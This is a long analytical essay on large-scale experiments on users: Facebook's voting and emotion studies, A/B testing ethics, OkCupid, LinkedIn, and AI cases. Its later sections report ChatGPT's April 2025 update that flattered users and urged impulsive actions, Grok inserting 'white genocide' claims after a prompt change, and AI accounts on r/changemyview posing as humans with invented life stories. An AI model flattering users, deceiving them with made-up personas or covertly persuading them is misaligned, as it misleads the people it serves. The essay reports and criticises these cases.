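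These estimates are rough, even with 61 million participants, because the two smaller groups limit the precision. The standard error of the main result was 0.17 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.06 and 0.72 points. The photos seem to have helped, since the social message also beat the plain banner by 0.39 points. But the comparison between the plain banner and no banner was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

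Bond and colleagues estimated that the message directly produced about 60,000 extra votes. *Social influence and political mobilization*, a follow-up study by Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), clarifies the method. An increase of 0.39 percentage points among 6.3 million matched users is about 24,600 votes. The records came from 13 states with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 gives a national estimate of about 61,000. The plausible range for the increase gives between 9,000 and 114,000 votes.

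### How the effect spread to friends

Bond and colleagues also looked for spillover by comparing the friends of people who saw the social message with the friends of people in the control group. Users had 149 friends on average, many of whom they hardly knew, so the researchers ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook. They called the top fifth "close friends", which gave each user about ten.

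A person's chance of voting rose by 0.224 percentage points for each close friend who received the message. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect on whether the person voted.

Standard statistical tests would exaggerate the certainty of this result, because they are designed for people who behave independently, and friends do not. The researchers instead kept the network of friendships fixed, shuffled the record of who had received which message, and recalculated the effect many times. In 95% of the shuffles, the effect was between −0.181 and 0.174 points, so chance alone would rarely produce 0.224. This is reasonable evidence, but the researchers called their cut-off for a close friend arbitrary, and it includes exactly the two tenths of friendships in which the effect on voting stood out.

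The researchers estimated that spillover to friends produced another 280,000 votes, for a total of 340,000, or about 0.14% of the voting-age population. If that is right, more than four-fifths of the extra votes came through friends.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with approval from a university review board. They tested the banner separately from stories in the feed about friends who had voted. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both and 73.91% among those assigned to neither, a difference that could easily be chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimated effect was 0.24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.03 to 0.44.

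People in the banner group could receive a phone notification, which led some to log in who otherwise wouldn't have. The people who logged in were therefore not comparable across groups, so the researchers included everyone they had matched to a voting record, whether or not they had logged in.

Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.24 points for being assigned to it directly. With five close friends per person, about two friends voted because of the banner for every person it influenced directly (5 × 0.10 / 0.24). The researchers estimated that the banner added 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends.

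Both experiments found that a banner can get people to vote and that the effect spreads to their close friends. Jones and colleagues found an effect per friend less than half as big as in 2010, even though their stricter definition of a close friend should have made it larger. The presidential election may explain this, since campaigns had already urged most potential voters to turn out.

### Withholding happy and sad posts

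*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether people pick up emotions from posts that aren't addressed to them. At the time, Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University. Kramer later said that Facebook wanted to investigate a common worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel worse.

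The experiment ran from 11 to 18 January 2012 and covered 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software labelled a post positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. Each time someone in one group loaded their feed, each positive post had a 10–90% chance of being left out, with the exact chance depending on the person's user ID. A second group lost negative posts in the same way. Omitted posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the person loaded the feed. Facebook added no posts.

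Each of the two treatment groups needed its own control group, because about 46.8% of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4% a negative one. Someone who lost 10% of their positive posts lost 4.68% of their whole feed, so a comparable person in the control group lost 4.68% of their posts, chosen without regard to emotion. Facebook therefore withheld posts from all four groups.

The researchers then measured the percentages of positive and negative words in people's own posts. The table shows each change in percentage points, followed by the *standard deviation effect*, which is the change divided by how much people normally differ on that measure.

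| Posts withheld | Positive words written | Negative words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 (0.02) | +0.04 (0.01) |
| Negative | +0.06 (0.008) | −0.07 (0.02) |

The paper gives the effect in the top right as 0.001, but this is probably a misprint, since the other statistics imply about 0.01.

People who saw fewer happy posts wrote slightly less happily, contrary to the worry that seeing friends' good news makes people feel worse. They also wrote 3.3% fewer words, while people who saw fewer sad posts wrote 0.3% fewer. Facebook had a commercial interest in that result because it makes money when people keep using the site.

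The effects on emotional words were extremely small. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni, in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook*, compared the largest to a treatment that makes American men about a twentieth of an inch taller. Pew Research Center described the findings as "not much, actually". Reliably detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people in each group, so no ordinary laboratory could have found it. By the same calculation, Facebook could probably have found its two main effects with about a quarter of the people it used.

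### Tiny effects on very many people

Participants who posted that week wrote about 200 words each, so a drop of 0.1 percentage points is a fifth of a word per person. If Facebook made the same change for 500 million people who wrote as much, they would post 100 million fewer positive words a week. Kramer and colleagues similarly argued that even the smallest effect was "not negligible" at Facebook's scale.

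We can't tell from either number whether the experiment hurt anyone, because very different patterns can produce the same average. Suppose that the words people write track their mood perfectly. An average drop of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone's mood fell by that amount, which nobody would notice. It could also mean that mood fell by two standard deviations for 1% of people and didn't change for anyone else. Those people would have gone roughly from an average mood to one in the lowest 2–3%, and among 500 million people there would be 5 million of them. Or many people could have become gloomier while slightly fewer cheered up.

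To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to check whether some groups, such as people with a history of depression, reacted more strongly than others, but the paper reports only averages. Anyone who changes the tone of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has the same problem.

Counting the people who cross a threshold can also mislead. Suppose moods follow a bell curve and we call someone distressed if they are at least two standard deviations below the initial average. If everyone's mood falls by 0.02 standard deviations, the share of distressed people rises from 2.28% to 2.39%. Among 500 million people, that is about 550,000 new cases of distress. But all of those people were already very close to the threshold, and none would notice the difference.

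Votes are different because an election depends on the total. If half of users vote, an increase of 0.39 percentage points is about 0.008 standard deviations, less than half the largest effect in the emotion experiment. But 340,000 additional votes count the same whether they come from people who were unlikely to vote or from people who were already close to voting. Bond and colleagues note that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the 2000 presidential election, by 537 votes.

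### Friends who never enrolled

The spillover in the voting experiment means that an experiment on one person is partly an experiment on the people around them. Most of the Facebook friends in that study were subjects too, since it included every adult user who logged in that day. But Bond and colleagues thought that some of the influence probably passed face to face. If so, it may well have reached relatives and housemates who had no Facebook account and whose votes nobody measured.

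The emotion experiment affected participants' friends in another way, by hiding what they wrote. If participants had as many friends as users in the voting experiment, together they had about 100 million friendships, mostly with people outside the study. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, analysed 2,790 comments on news articles about the experiment and found that some readers worried about the effect on friends. One asked what would happen to a friendship if a friend's news never appeared, and wrote that "more people than just the research subject were manipulated".

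Most public concern was about users who saw fewer happy posts, but hiding negative posts may have been riskier for the friends who wrote them. Someone who wrote that they felt hopeless and wanted company would probably have used a negative word, so the software could have hidden the post from people who might have replied. The paper doesn't mention any exception for such posts.

If the researchers were right about contagion, the experiment should also have affected participants' friends, who read the slightly gloomier or happier posts that participants wrote. This problem arises in any similar experiment that finds emotional contagion, because the finding is itself evidence that the experiment affected people outside it.

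Researchers can study emotional contagion without changing anyone's feed. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn, Kramer and colleagues (2014) found that rain affected the emotional content of people's posts, and also that of their friends' posts in other cities where it wasn't raining. In *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, Ferrara and Yang (2015) observed a sample of Twitter users for a week, noting the ethical concerns about changing what people see. These methods give weaker evidence about causes than a randomised experiment, especially when researchers only observe, but they don't create new risks for the people being studied.

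### The argument over the emotion experiment

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had accepted Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined, "constituting informed consent for this research". The surgeon David Gorski, writing in Science-Based Medicine, pointed out that the policy contained none of the usual elements of informed consent, such as the study's purpose, its risks and the right to refuse. He endorsed a comparison with a patient who signs a general hospital form and then unknowingly becomes part of a psychiatric experiment.

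Facebook's data use policy did not mention research when the experiment took place, according to *Facebook's Emotional Contagion Experiment as a Challenge to Research Ethics* (Jouhki, Lauk and colleagues, 2016). Cornell's review board had decided that the project fell outside its responsibility. The journal's editor-in-chief later expressed concern about the lack of consent and of any chance to opt out, in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014).

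Researchers can ask for consent first and then randomly assign those who agree, so Yarkoni was mistaken when he replied that asking would have spoiled the experiment because the groups would no longer have been random. The real drawbacks are that volunteers may differ from other users and may behave differently if they know what the study is about. In a later Facebook experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the researchers recruited people who also answered surveys, and changed how much they saw from politically like-minded sources without telling them which group they were in. The participants used Facebook more than most people and were relatively well educated, so the researchers weighted the results to represent ordinary users. Once the emotion experiment was over, Facebook could also have told people about it without affecting the results.

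Another objection was that nobody screened out vulnerable people. The only requirement the paper gives is using Facebook in English, so the sample presumably included teenagers and people with depression. If one person in 20 was depressed, each group of about 155,000 included some 7,750 depressed people. *All the world's a laboratory* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) cites criteria for social experiments that require researchers to exclude or protect vulnerable people. Without asking for volunteers, Facebook would have had to guess from people's data who was depressed, which is intrusive and would have wrongly flagged many people. This is another reason to recruit volunteers, who can answer a few questions about their health first.

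Critics also doubted that the experiment measured emotions. The psychologist John Grohol pointed out that word-counting software finds a positive word in "I am not happy". Gorski agreed with him that the results were probably "statistical blips". That conclusion is too strong, because word-counting errors should affect the experimental and control groups about equally, and chance would almost never produce the larger effects in a sample this size.

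The stronger criticism is that words are a poor measure of feelings. Yarkoni gives the example of someone who is about to post about a wonderful day at the beach, sees that an acquaintance's father has died, and decides not to. Their mood may not have changed. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues, in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, also questioned whether counting emotion words reveals how people feel, and other researchers have found only weak correlations between word counts and mood questionnaires. Panger, at the University of California, Berkeley, called for experiments on Facebook and well-being that were better designed and more careful about consent.

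This criticism makes the experiment harder both to condemn and to defend. If word counts are a poor measure of mood, some headlines were wrong to claim the study showed that Facebook had made people sad. Yarkoni also argued that the experiment was harmless because its effect was so small, but a small effect on word counts would then be weak evidence of a small effect on feelings.

Yarkoni's other arguments don't depend on the measure. He pointed out that Facebook's feed has always been an artificial selection, that web companies run many experiments to increase revenue, and that this experiment only removed some emotional posts. He concluded that it added no significant risk beyond that of using Facebook. Puschmann and Bozdag answered that a practice can be common without being right. Yarkoni also assumed at first that most users knew companies experimented on them, but he admitted after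 reading people's reactions that he had been wrong. That matters a lot because people can't be said to have accepted a practice they have never heard of.

He also feared that the outrage would teach Facebook to keep its experiments secret. Others had similar concerns. The ethicist Michelle Meyer and five co-authors published a statement, on behalf of 27 other ethicists, that rejected the most sweeping criticism. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* mentions their warning that such criticism could discourage research. Salganik notes in *Bit by Bit* that companies may have stopped talking about such experiments. This is a good reason not to punish publication more than the experiment itself, but it doesn't justify excusing the experiment. If only companies that publish face criticism, outsiders need some other way to find out what the rest are doing.

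### Why the voting experiment caused less anger

Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* reported in 2012 that users had taken part "unwittingly", and there was no comparable outcry. Withholding posts doesn't explain it either. Puschmann and Bozdag mention an earlier study of how information spreads, in which Facebook randomly blocked some posts from the feeds of a pool of about 250 million users.

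Jouhki and colleagues suggest that people accept open attempts to influence them more readily than hidden ones. A user who didn't know about the experiment could still see the banner, understand its purpose and ignore it, but someone whose feed was missing a few cheerful posts could do none of this.

The aims were also different. Most people approve of voting, and James Fowler, one of the researchers, told Smithsonian Magazine that turnout was "incredibly important to the democratic process" (*How a Facebook Experiment Increased Real-World Election Turnout*). The aim of making people sad doesn't have that appeal. Hallinan and colleagues found that commenters paid far more attention to the group they believed had seen sadder feeds than to the others. Some commenters thought that anyone who could control their emotions could also control their opinions and actions.

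Anger is therefore a poor guide to which experiment mattered more. The voting experiment changed what people did offline, and public records confirmed it. Facebook assigned the banner at random, so it didn't deliberately favour either party, but a company could use the same method to do so. Puschmann and Bozdag cite the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that a company able to persuade people to vote could also persuade them to vote for a particular candidate.

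A banner that raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points would produce 537 extra votes if Facebook showed it only to some 138,000 supporters of one candidate, without changing anyone's mind. That figure excludes any spillover to their friends. Facebook would not have to ask users whom they supported, since a model can often predict their politics from their Likes.

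## Product tests by platforms and AI companies

Facebook's voting and emotion experiments became famous because researchers published them in scientific journals. Companies run most of their experiments to decide how to change a product and usually keep the results to themselves. AI companies now test chatbots the same way.

### How an A/B test works

An A/B test is a randomised experiment that compares two versions of a product. For example, a website might test a designer's idea that a green button would get more visitors to sign up than the current blue one.

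1. The company chooses the measure that will decide the matter, here the share of visitors who sign up.
2. Software assigns each visitor at random to the blue button (A) or the green one (B), and keeps returning visitors in the same group.
3. After a week or two, an analyst compares the sign-up rates and works out how big a difference chance alone could produce.
4. If green wins, everyone gets green. If it loses, the company keeps blue, and visitors never learn that there was a green button.

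The groups have to be huge because most changes do very little. If the green button raises the sign-up rate from 10% to 10.1%, the company needs about 1.4 million visitors in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Small tests can give very misleading results. Kohavi and colleagues (2026) repeated a test that had found a 55% effect from 919 visits. In three new experiments, each with about two to three million users, the estimated effect was between 0.16% and 0.73%, and chance could explain all three results.

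### Research or product improvement

The US Common Rule defines research by its purpose, as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A professor who wants to know whether people trust green buttons is therefore doing research and normally needs a review board's decision first, while a company that shows the same buttons to the same people to get more sign-ups is improving its product. The rule also usually doesn't cover work that a company funds itself.

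Medicine also distinguishes research from "quality improvement". *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) notes that hospitals often classify tests of safety checklists as the latter, which exempts the tests from the federal rules on review and consent.

The distinction is practical, since no company could wait for a committee to review every small change to its website, such as moving a button. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* rates the risk of most platform tests as minimal, but warns that their users have no human-subject protections. It suggests that researchers who study sensitive topics or use deception should work on a site they control, where they can ask for consent or debrief people afterwards. However, sorting experiments by purpose does not show how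 much risk they pose to the people in them.

Academics can also run research through a company's product. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads* used Meta's A/B testing tool to compare advertisements for COVID-19 vaccination in six countries. The University of Texas at Austin's review board found the study exempt from full review. The researchers did not ask for consent, because Meta handled all contact with users and gave the researchers only totals. Sharing only totals protects people's privacy from the researchers, but the advertisements might still change someone's mind about a vaccine.

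### OkCupid's false match scores

In July 2014, a month after the row over the emotion experiment began, OkCupid co-founder Rudder (2014) described the dating site's own tests in a blog post titled *We Experiment On Human Beings!* He told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time.

OkCupid's algorithm gave each pair of users a percentage for how well they matched. In the most controversial test, the site told pairs with a score of 30% that their score was 90%. The Daily Dot quotes the post's finding that these users sent more first messages. In *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discuss the opposite lie, in which OkCupid told another group that good matches were bad ones.

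The experiment addressed a sensible question, whether two people with a 90% score get on because the score reflects something about them or because seeing it encourages them to make an effort. To tell these explanations apart, the site can vary the displayed score separately from the real one, then compare pairs who see the same score but have different real scores, and pairs who have the same real score but see different ones. According to International Business Times' *OKCupid Admits Deliberately Mismatching Singles in Psychological Experiment*, Rudder concluded that people who believe they are a good match act like one, even when they should be wrong for each other.

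OkCupid could have checked its algorithm without lying to users. It could have hidden the score from some pairs and seen whether the real 90% matches still got on better than the 30% ones. It needed false scores only to test the power of suggestion. False scores go further than the incomplete disclosure that the Belmont commission was prepared to accept. They could also lead someone to spend an evening with a person OkCupid considered unsuitable, or not to write to a promising match.

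OkCupid's terms said that it might use people's data, but Prindle Institute's *Social Media Experiments* points out that the site did not request or receive informed consent to the tests. PressThink's *Listener's guide to Christian Rudder explaining why OkCupid experimented with unwitting users* (2014) reports that when an interviewer asked Rudder about hiring an ethicist to vet the tests, he replied, "To wring his hands all day for a hundred thousand dollars a year?"

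### LinkedIn's experiments on acquaintances

LinkedIn's experiments may have affected more important parts of people's lives, though the company lied to nobody. The professional networking site's "People You May Know" feature suggests new connections. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* describes how engineers adjusting this feature ended up running social experiments. LinkedIn randomly varied how many *weak ties* (people who shared few contacts with the member) and how many *strong ties* it suggested to members.

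Academics and LinkedIn employees later used the records to test the sociologist Mark Granovetter's theory that acquaintances are especially useful for finding work because they hear about jobs your friends don't. The experiments, from 2015 and 2019, covered more than 20 million people, who formed about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs.

The researchers measured the strength of a tie as

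*M* / (*A* + *B* − *M* − 2),

where *M* is the number of contacts two people share, and *A* and *B* are their total numbers of contacts. The 2 removes the pair themselves, who appear in each other's lists. If one person has 100 contacts, the other has 112, and they share 10, the strength is 10/200, or 0.05.

The researchers counted a connection as leading to a job if one person joined a company at least a year after the other had worked there, and at least a year after the two connected. This measure doesn't prove that the acquaintance helped. Such job moves also take a long time to observe, so the researchers had to count job applications instead when they compared industries using the 2019 data.

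Members choose whom to connect with, and ambitious people may both collect acquaintances and change jobs often. The researchers therefore used only the differences in people's networks that came from random assignment. Strong ties looked more useful before this correction. After it, the chance of getting a job rose with the number of shared contacts up to about ten, then fell. Connections who rarely messaged each other helped most. Weak ties also led to more applications in industries that depend heavily on software, while strong ties led to more in less digital industries.

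Members whom LinkedIn steered towards close contacts therefore probably missed some job opportunities, and had no way of knowing it. Any one connection had less than a 1% chance of leading to a job, but there were a great many connections. We can't tell how many people gained or lost overall. Someone who gets a job through an acquaintance often gets it instead of another applicant, who may never have used LinkedIn. The researchers checked for some kinds of spillover, such as changes in how many connection requests people received, but their data didn't cover rival applicants.

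MIT's review board approved the study. The academics were analysing experiments that LinkedIn had run for its own purposes, so the board could protect members' data but could not change which members LinkedIn had introduced to each other.

LinkedIn has a better defence than OkCupid. It has to recommend somebody, and nobody knew which recommendations would help most. Non-experimental statistics suggested that strong ties were more helpful, so a company that relied on them would probably have given job seekers worse suggestions.

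### What people object to

Michelle Meyer, an ethicist who had defended online experiments after the Facebook row, suspected that much of the anger at such tests was inconsistent. Across 16 studies, Meyer and colleagues asked 5,873 people to judge decisions in short stories. In one story, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director printed the precautions on ID badges, and others read that the director put them on posters. A third group read that the director ran an experiment that randomly assigned patients to one or the other.

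On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), people rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. No version of the story mentioned consent, but in the four studies where the researchers sorted people's comments, 18% of those who judged an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, compared with fewer than 1% of those who judged a single policy. Healthcare workers reacted much like everyone else.

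Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is unacceptable to 30% of people, but an experiment that serves one or the other at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. They reanalysed seven of the nine topics Meyer's team had studied and estimated that people would have rated whichever policy they liked less at 3.44 on average, about the same as the 3.48 for the experiments. They also thought the hospital story was unfair, because only the experiment makes the director seem to withhold a known safety measure from some patients for no stated reason.

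In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), 1,955 people each judged two policies and an experiment comparing them, so each person's view of the experiment could be compared with their view of the policies. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower on average than people's least favourite policy. About 24% objected to the experiment while accepting both policies. But 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three options, so the dislike was far from universal.

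Attempts to replicate experiment aversion have had mixed results. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Nina Mazar, Christian Elbæk and Panagiotis Mitkidis, who extended the work to several Western countries and changed the wording. Only their exact replication of an original study found the aversion. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six studies changed so many details at once that nobody could tell which ones mattered. They added that some of the measures still showed an aversion.

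People's choices may also differ from their moral judgments. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about ways to persuade poor households to replace old refrigerators. While 39% called an experiment the most morally appropriate option, 61% said they would prefer or choose one. When the choice could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a smaller group of officials and practitioners. Unlike ordinary citizens, however, participants could earn money by predicting the results, which gave them an extra reason to want good evidence.

 

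Some people seem to dislike experiments in themselves, though how many depends on the question. But these studies compared policies that most people found acceptable. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the famous online cases included something objectionable in itself, such as OkCupid's lies.

Reactions to the Facebook emotion experiment also varied too much for a single explanation. Hallinan and colleagues sorted comments on news articles into four themes. Some people were shocked that Facebook ran experiments at all. Others were upset about manipulation, including some who hadn't known that software selected their posts. A third group mocked everyone else for being surprised, and a fourth saw the experiment as normal business practice. Hardly anyone weighed the benefits of the research. Several wanted to know whether they had been in the experiment but had no way to find out. Commenters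 are an unusual sample, but their disagreement suggests that companies can't assume users share their idea of what is normal. The researchers thought people might react better to studies they had opted into, even if the details stayed hidden.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

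The problem began in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user describes a terrible business plan. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 3 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the reward and approval for 10%, the candid answer scores higher overall, 7.5 to 5.4. If quality counts for 60% and approval for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.6 to 6.0, even if nobody decided that the model should flatter people.

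Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the users who tried it in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, giving the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had seen that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

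The A/B test correctly showed that users liked the model. But because people often like flattery, neither the test nor the thumbs-up signal used in training could reliably detect it, so the test was not an independent check on that signal.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates. It also said it would block a release over problems with deception or personality, even if A/B results looked good. It proposed an "alpha" phase for users who choose to try a model early, which is closer to consent than an ordinary A/B test.

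OpenAI already had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its release checks. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on the company's forum, links to an OpenAI report on emotional use of ChatGPT and to a randomised trial with the MIT Media Lab. Trials and studies of chat logs raise different consent problems. Researchers running a trial can ask every participant for consent first. Chat logs cover far more people and show how they behave outside a study, but they include users who confided in a chatbot without expecting their conversations to be used in a study of loneliness. Published work also tends to face more scrutiny than internal work, because a company that reads its logs to adjust a model can call that maintenance rather than research, while a university that joins in to publish the findings may need a review board's approval.

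### Grok's unprompted political claims

A company can also change a chatbot without any test. Early on 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, when they had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary.

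Grok's replies about "white genocide" stopped within hours, and many were deleted. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that broke its internal policies, CNBC Africa reported. It had given the same explanation for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025), which also reports that Grok's system prompts later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. xAI also promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without a review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

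Users noticed this change because it was clumsy. If the new instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, many people might have taken the answers for Grok's ordinary output. Internal review can stop a rogue employee, but it won't stop a change that the company's leaders want. Publishing the prompt helps outsiders spot such a change, although it doesn't reveal changes made through training.

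### When testing protects users

Meyer and colleagues argue that an untested policy is often just one arm of an experiment that nobody ran. After the OkCupid affair, an article in The Conversation similarly argued that people should be pleased when companies test their ideas instead of relying on an entrepreneur's guess. Testing does limit how many people a bad change reaches. If OpenAI tries a bad update on 1% of 500 million users, it exposes 5 million people, but if it releases the update without a test, it exposes all 500 million.

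Relying on product tests to prevent harm assumes that the test will reveal the harm and that the company will then stop. OpenAI tested an update, and the good result helped persuade it to overrule the people who had noticed a problem.

Rare harms are difficult to detect even with the right measure. Suppose a new chatbot raises the rate of some serious crisis from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000. In a test with 50,000 people in each group, there would be about 5 cases in the old version's group and 10 in the new one's, a difference that could easily be chance. With 500,000 in each group, the counts would be about 50 and 100, which is convincing, but by then the new version would have harmed about 50 people. A company can reduce that number by checking the results as they come in and stopping early, but only if it is counting crises.

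Harms that develop slowly may not appear in a short test, however many people take part. Someone who comes to rely on a chatbot instead of friends might be delighted with it for the first few weeks. The harm could even look like success on the usual commercial measures, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot for hours raises its engagement figures.

The case for testing is strongest when people would accept either version if they knew about the test, and when the company measures something they care about for long enough to see it change. LinkedIn's experiments came fairly close to this, because job moves matter to its members, although it could have told them that it was varying their suggestions. An AI company could ask volunteers to use different versions of a chatbot for several months, and regularly ask them about their sleep, their friendships and any advice they regretted taking.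 This would take longer than collecting a week of thumbs-up clicks, but it might show whether the people who liked the product were better off for using it.

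## The covert AI experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had language models argue with members of r/changemyview from accounts presented as human, without telling the members or moderators. This intervention was more direct than Facebook's changes to which friends' posts people saw or OkCupid's change to a number beside a stranger's profile.

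r/changemyview is a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Direct replies to the post must challenge some part of it. If a comment changes the poster's view, even in part, the poster awards it a *delta*. The forum therefore provides a public record of attempts to persuade people, with the successes marked.

### How the system wrote a reply

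The researchers, who remain anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they wrote before the experiment had ended. Their system worked in six steps:

1. A language model screened new posts and rejected any that needed knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models writing the replies didn't have.
2. The system assigned each remaining post at random to a generic, personalised or community-style reply, and balanced the groups by topic and reading difficulty.
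3. If the reply was to be personalised, another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies. Generic replies drew only on the post itself, and personalised ones also used the five guesses. Community-style replies came from a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas in the past.
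5. Another model judged the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. One of the team's accounts posted the winner, usually about 15 minutes after the first step and never less than 10, so that the speed of the reply wouldn't look suspicious.

The abstract doesn't mention that the models could invent a life story. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes planned instructions that told a model not to lie about facts or real events, but let it make up a persona with past experiences. This distinction is strange because readers take a commenter's account of their own past as fact.

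The researchers said that one of them had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful content, but their study plan allowed them to review a comment shortly after it appeared.

### How often the replies succeeded

The team had replied to 1,061 posts by the time it wrote the abstract. It excluded 583 that were later deleted, leaving 478. The first column of figures below shows how often a reply to one of these 478 posts won a delta, with the plausible range in brackets. The last column shows a worst case, explained below.

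| Who or what wrote the comment | Won a delta | If no deleted post produced one |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% (13–25%) | 8.1% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% (12–23%) | 7.6% |
| AI, community-style | 9.0% (5–14%) | 4.1% |
| Human members | 2.7% (2–3%) | – |

The researchers concluded that their replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They also calculated that the personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and 98% of a smaller group who had already won at least 30 deltas. They wrote that this was close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI.

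The experiment randomised only the kind of AI reply, so its comparison of generic and personalised replies is fairly reliable. Its comparison of AI with humans was not randomised, and three things could have inflated the difference.

### Deleted posts

The researchers lost more than half of the posts in their sample after the AI had replied to them, so the replies may have affected which posts remained. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, calls this post-treatment bias and argues that it could explain the entire effect. If posters who lose interest in a discussion tend to delete it and award no deltas, excluding their posts would raise the success rate of anyone who had commented on them.

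We can bound the effect of the deletions by assuming that, at worst, no deleted post produced a delta. If the three groups were equally large, the average success rate among the 478 remaining posts was (18.0 + 16.8 + 9.0) / 3 = 14.6%, or about 70 deltas. Across all 1,061 posts, 70 deltas is a success rate of 6.6%.

That is less than half the published rate but more than double the human rate, so Munger's claim is too strong if the human figure is right. But the worst-case rate for the community-style replies is 4.1%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 7%, which includes the human rate.

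The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments across the whole experiment, or 7.7%. The check is imperfect because some of those comments may have been follow-ups in the same discussion or hidden from other users by Reddit. But 7.7% is much closer to the worst case than to the published figures.

### Quiet threads and crowded ones

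Of all direct human replies to posts, 2.7% led to a delta, so a discussion with a hundred human replies counts ten times as much toward the human rate as one with ten. The AI normally replied once to each post, so both discussions count equally toward its success rate.

This matters because authors will engage with only so many replies. Suppose one post gets 10 human replies and another gets 90, and each author awards two deltas. The human success rate is 4 in 100, or 4%. Suppose an AI also replies once to each post and is exactly as persuasive as the average human there. Its chance of a delta is 20% on the first post and 2.2% on the second, an average of 11%. The AI would appear nearly three times as persuasive as the humans despite being no better.

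Nobody has shown how much of the real gap comes from crowding. The researchers found that arriving early didn't account for their replies' success, and that results were similar across topics. Neither check tests for crowding, which would require comparing each AI reply with the human replies to the same post.

The screening in the first step may also have helped the AI. The experiment began in the month of a US presidential election, and the system avoided posts that depended on recent events. People may well be more willing to change their minds about tipping in restaurants than about a candidate they have just voted for.

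### Liars against honest amateurs

Willison also pointed out that the AI could make things up. One account invented a Hispanic wife, her parents' emigration from El Salvador and her whole family's voting habits. If debaters who invent convenient experiences do better than those who stick to the truth, the experiment may have measured the value of lying rather than the skill of a language model.

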